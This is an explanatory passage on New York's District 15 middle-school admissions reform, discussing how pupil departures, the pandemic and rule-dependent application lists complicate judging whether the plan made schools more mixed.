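Pupils leaving can also make a school look more mixed than it is. Suppose a school has 40 priority pupils and 60 others. If 20 of the others leave and nobody replaces them, the priority share rises from 40 to 50 per cent without the school admitting any more priority pupils. At Dewey, departures had the opposite effect and kept the school as it was. The share of priority pupils therefore needs to be read alongside the number of children in each group.

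Later years are harder to interpret because the pandemic closed schools and led some families to leave the city. In December 2020 New York also suspended screens at all its middle schools, so District 15, which had already removed its screens, could no longer be compared with districts that still used them. The plan's reach is also limited. Finn cites an estimate by Richard Kahlenberg, a supporter of integration, that only nine of the city's 32 districts have populations varied enough for an assignment rule to make much difference.

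Application lists record what families asked for, but they don't avoid these problems, because the lists depend on the rules too. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rules, Choice, and Chance* that families may change how they form and report their preferences when a rule changes. Under the screens, a District 15 mother might have left a popular school off the form because her son's poor marks gave him no chance there. She could have listed it after the reform even if her tastes had not changed.

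A rule can also change results on the usual measure of success without changing anyone's tastes. In an example from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, four students compete for places at four schools. When each must list at least one school, three get their first choice and one gets no place. When each must list at least three, all four get a place but only two get their first choice. The student who had no place now takes a seat at a second-choice school, and the student displaced from it goes elsewhere. Whether the change counts as an improvement depends on whether officials measure success by first choices or by the number of unplaced students.

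The same caution applies to a mixed intake in District 15. If more families in the priority groups list a popular school after the reform, the old lists probably understated their demand for it. If fewer high-scoring pupils list it, they may have lost interest or moved to a charter school without filling in the form. Following every fifth-grader in the district, including those who leave, would distinguish these possibilities better than comparing the lists of those who remain.
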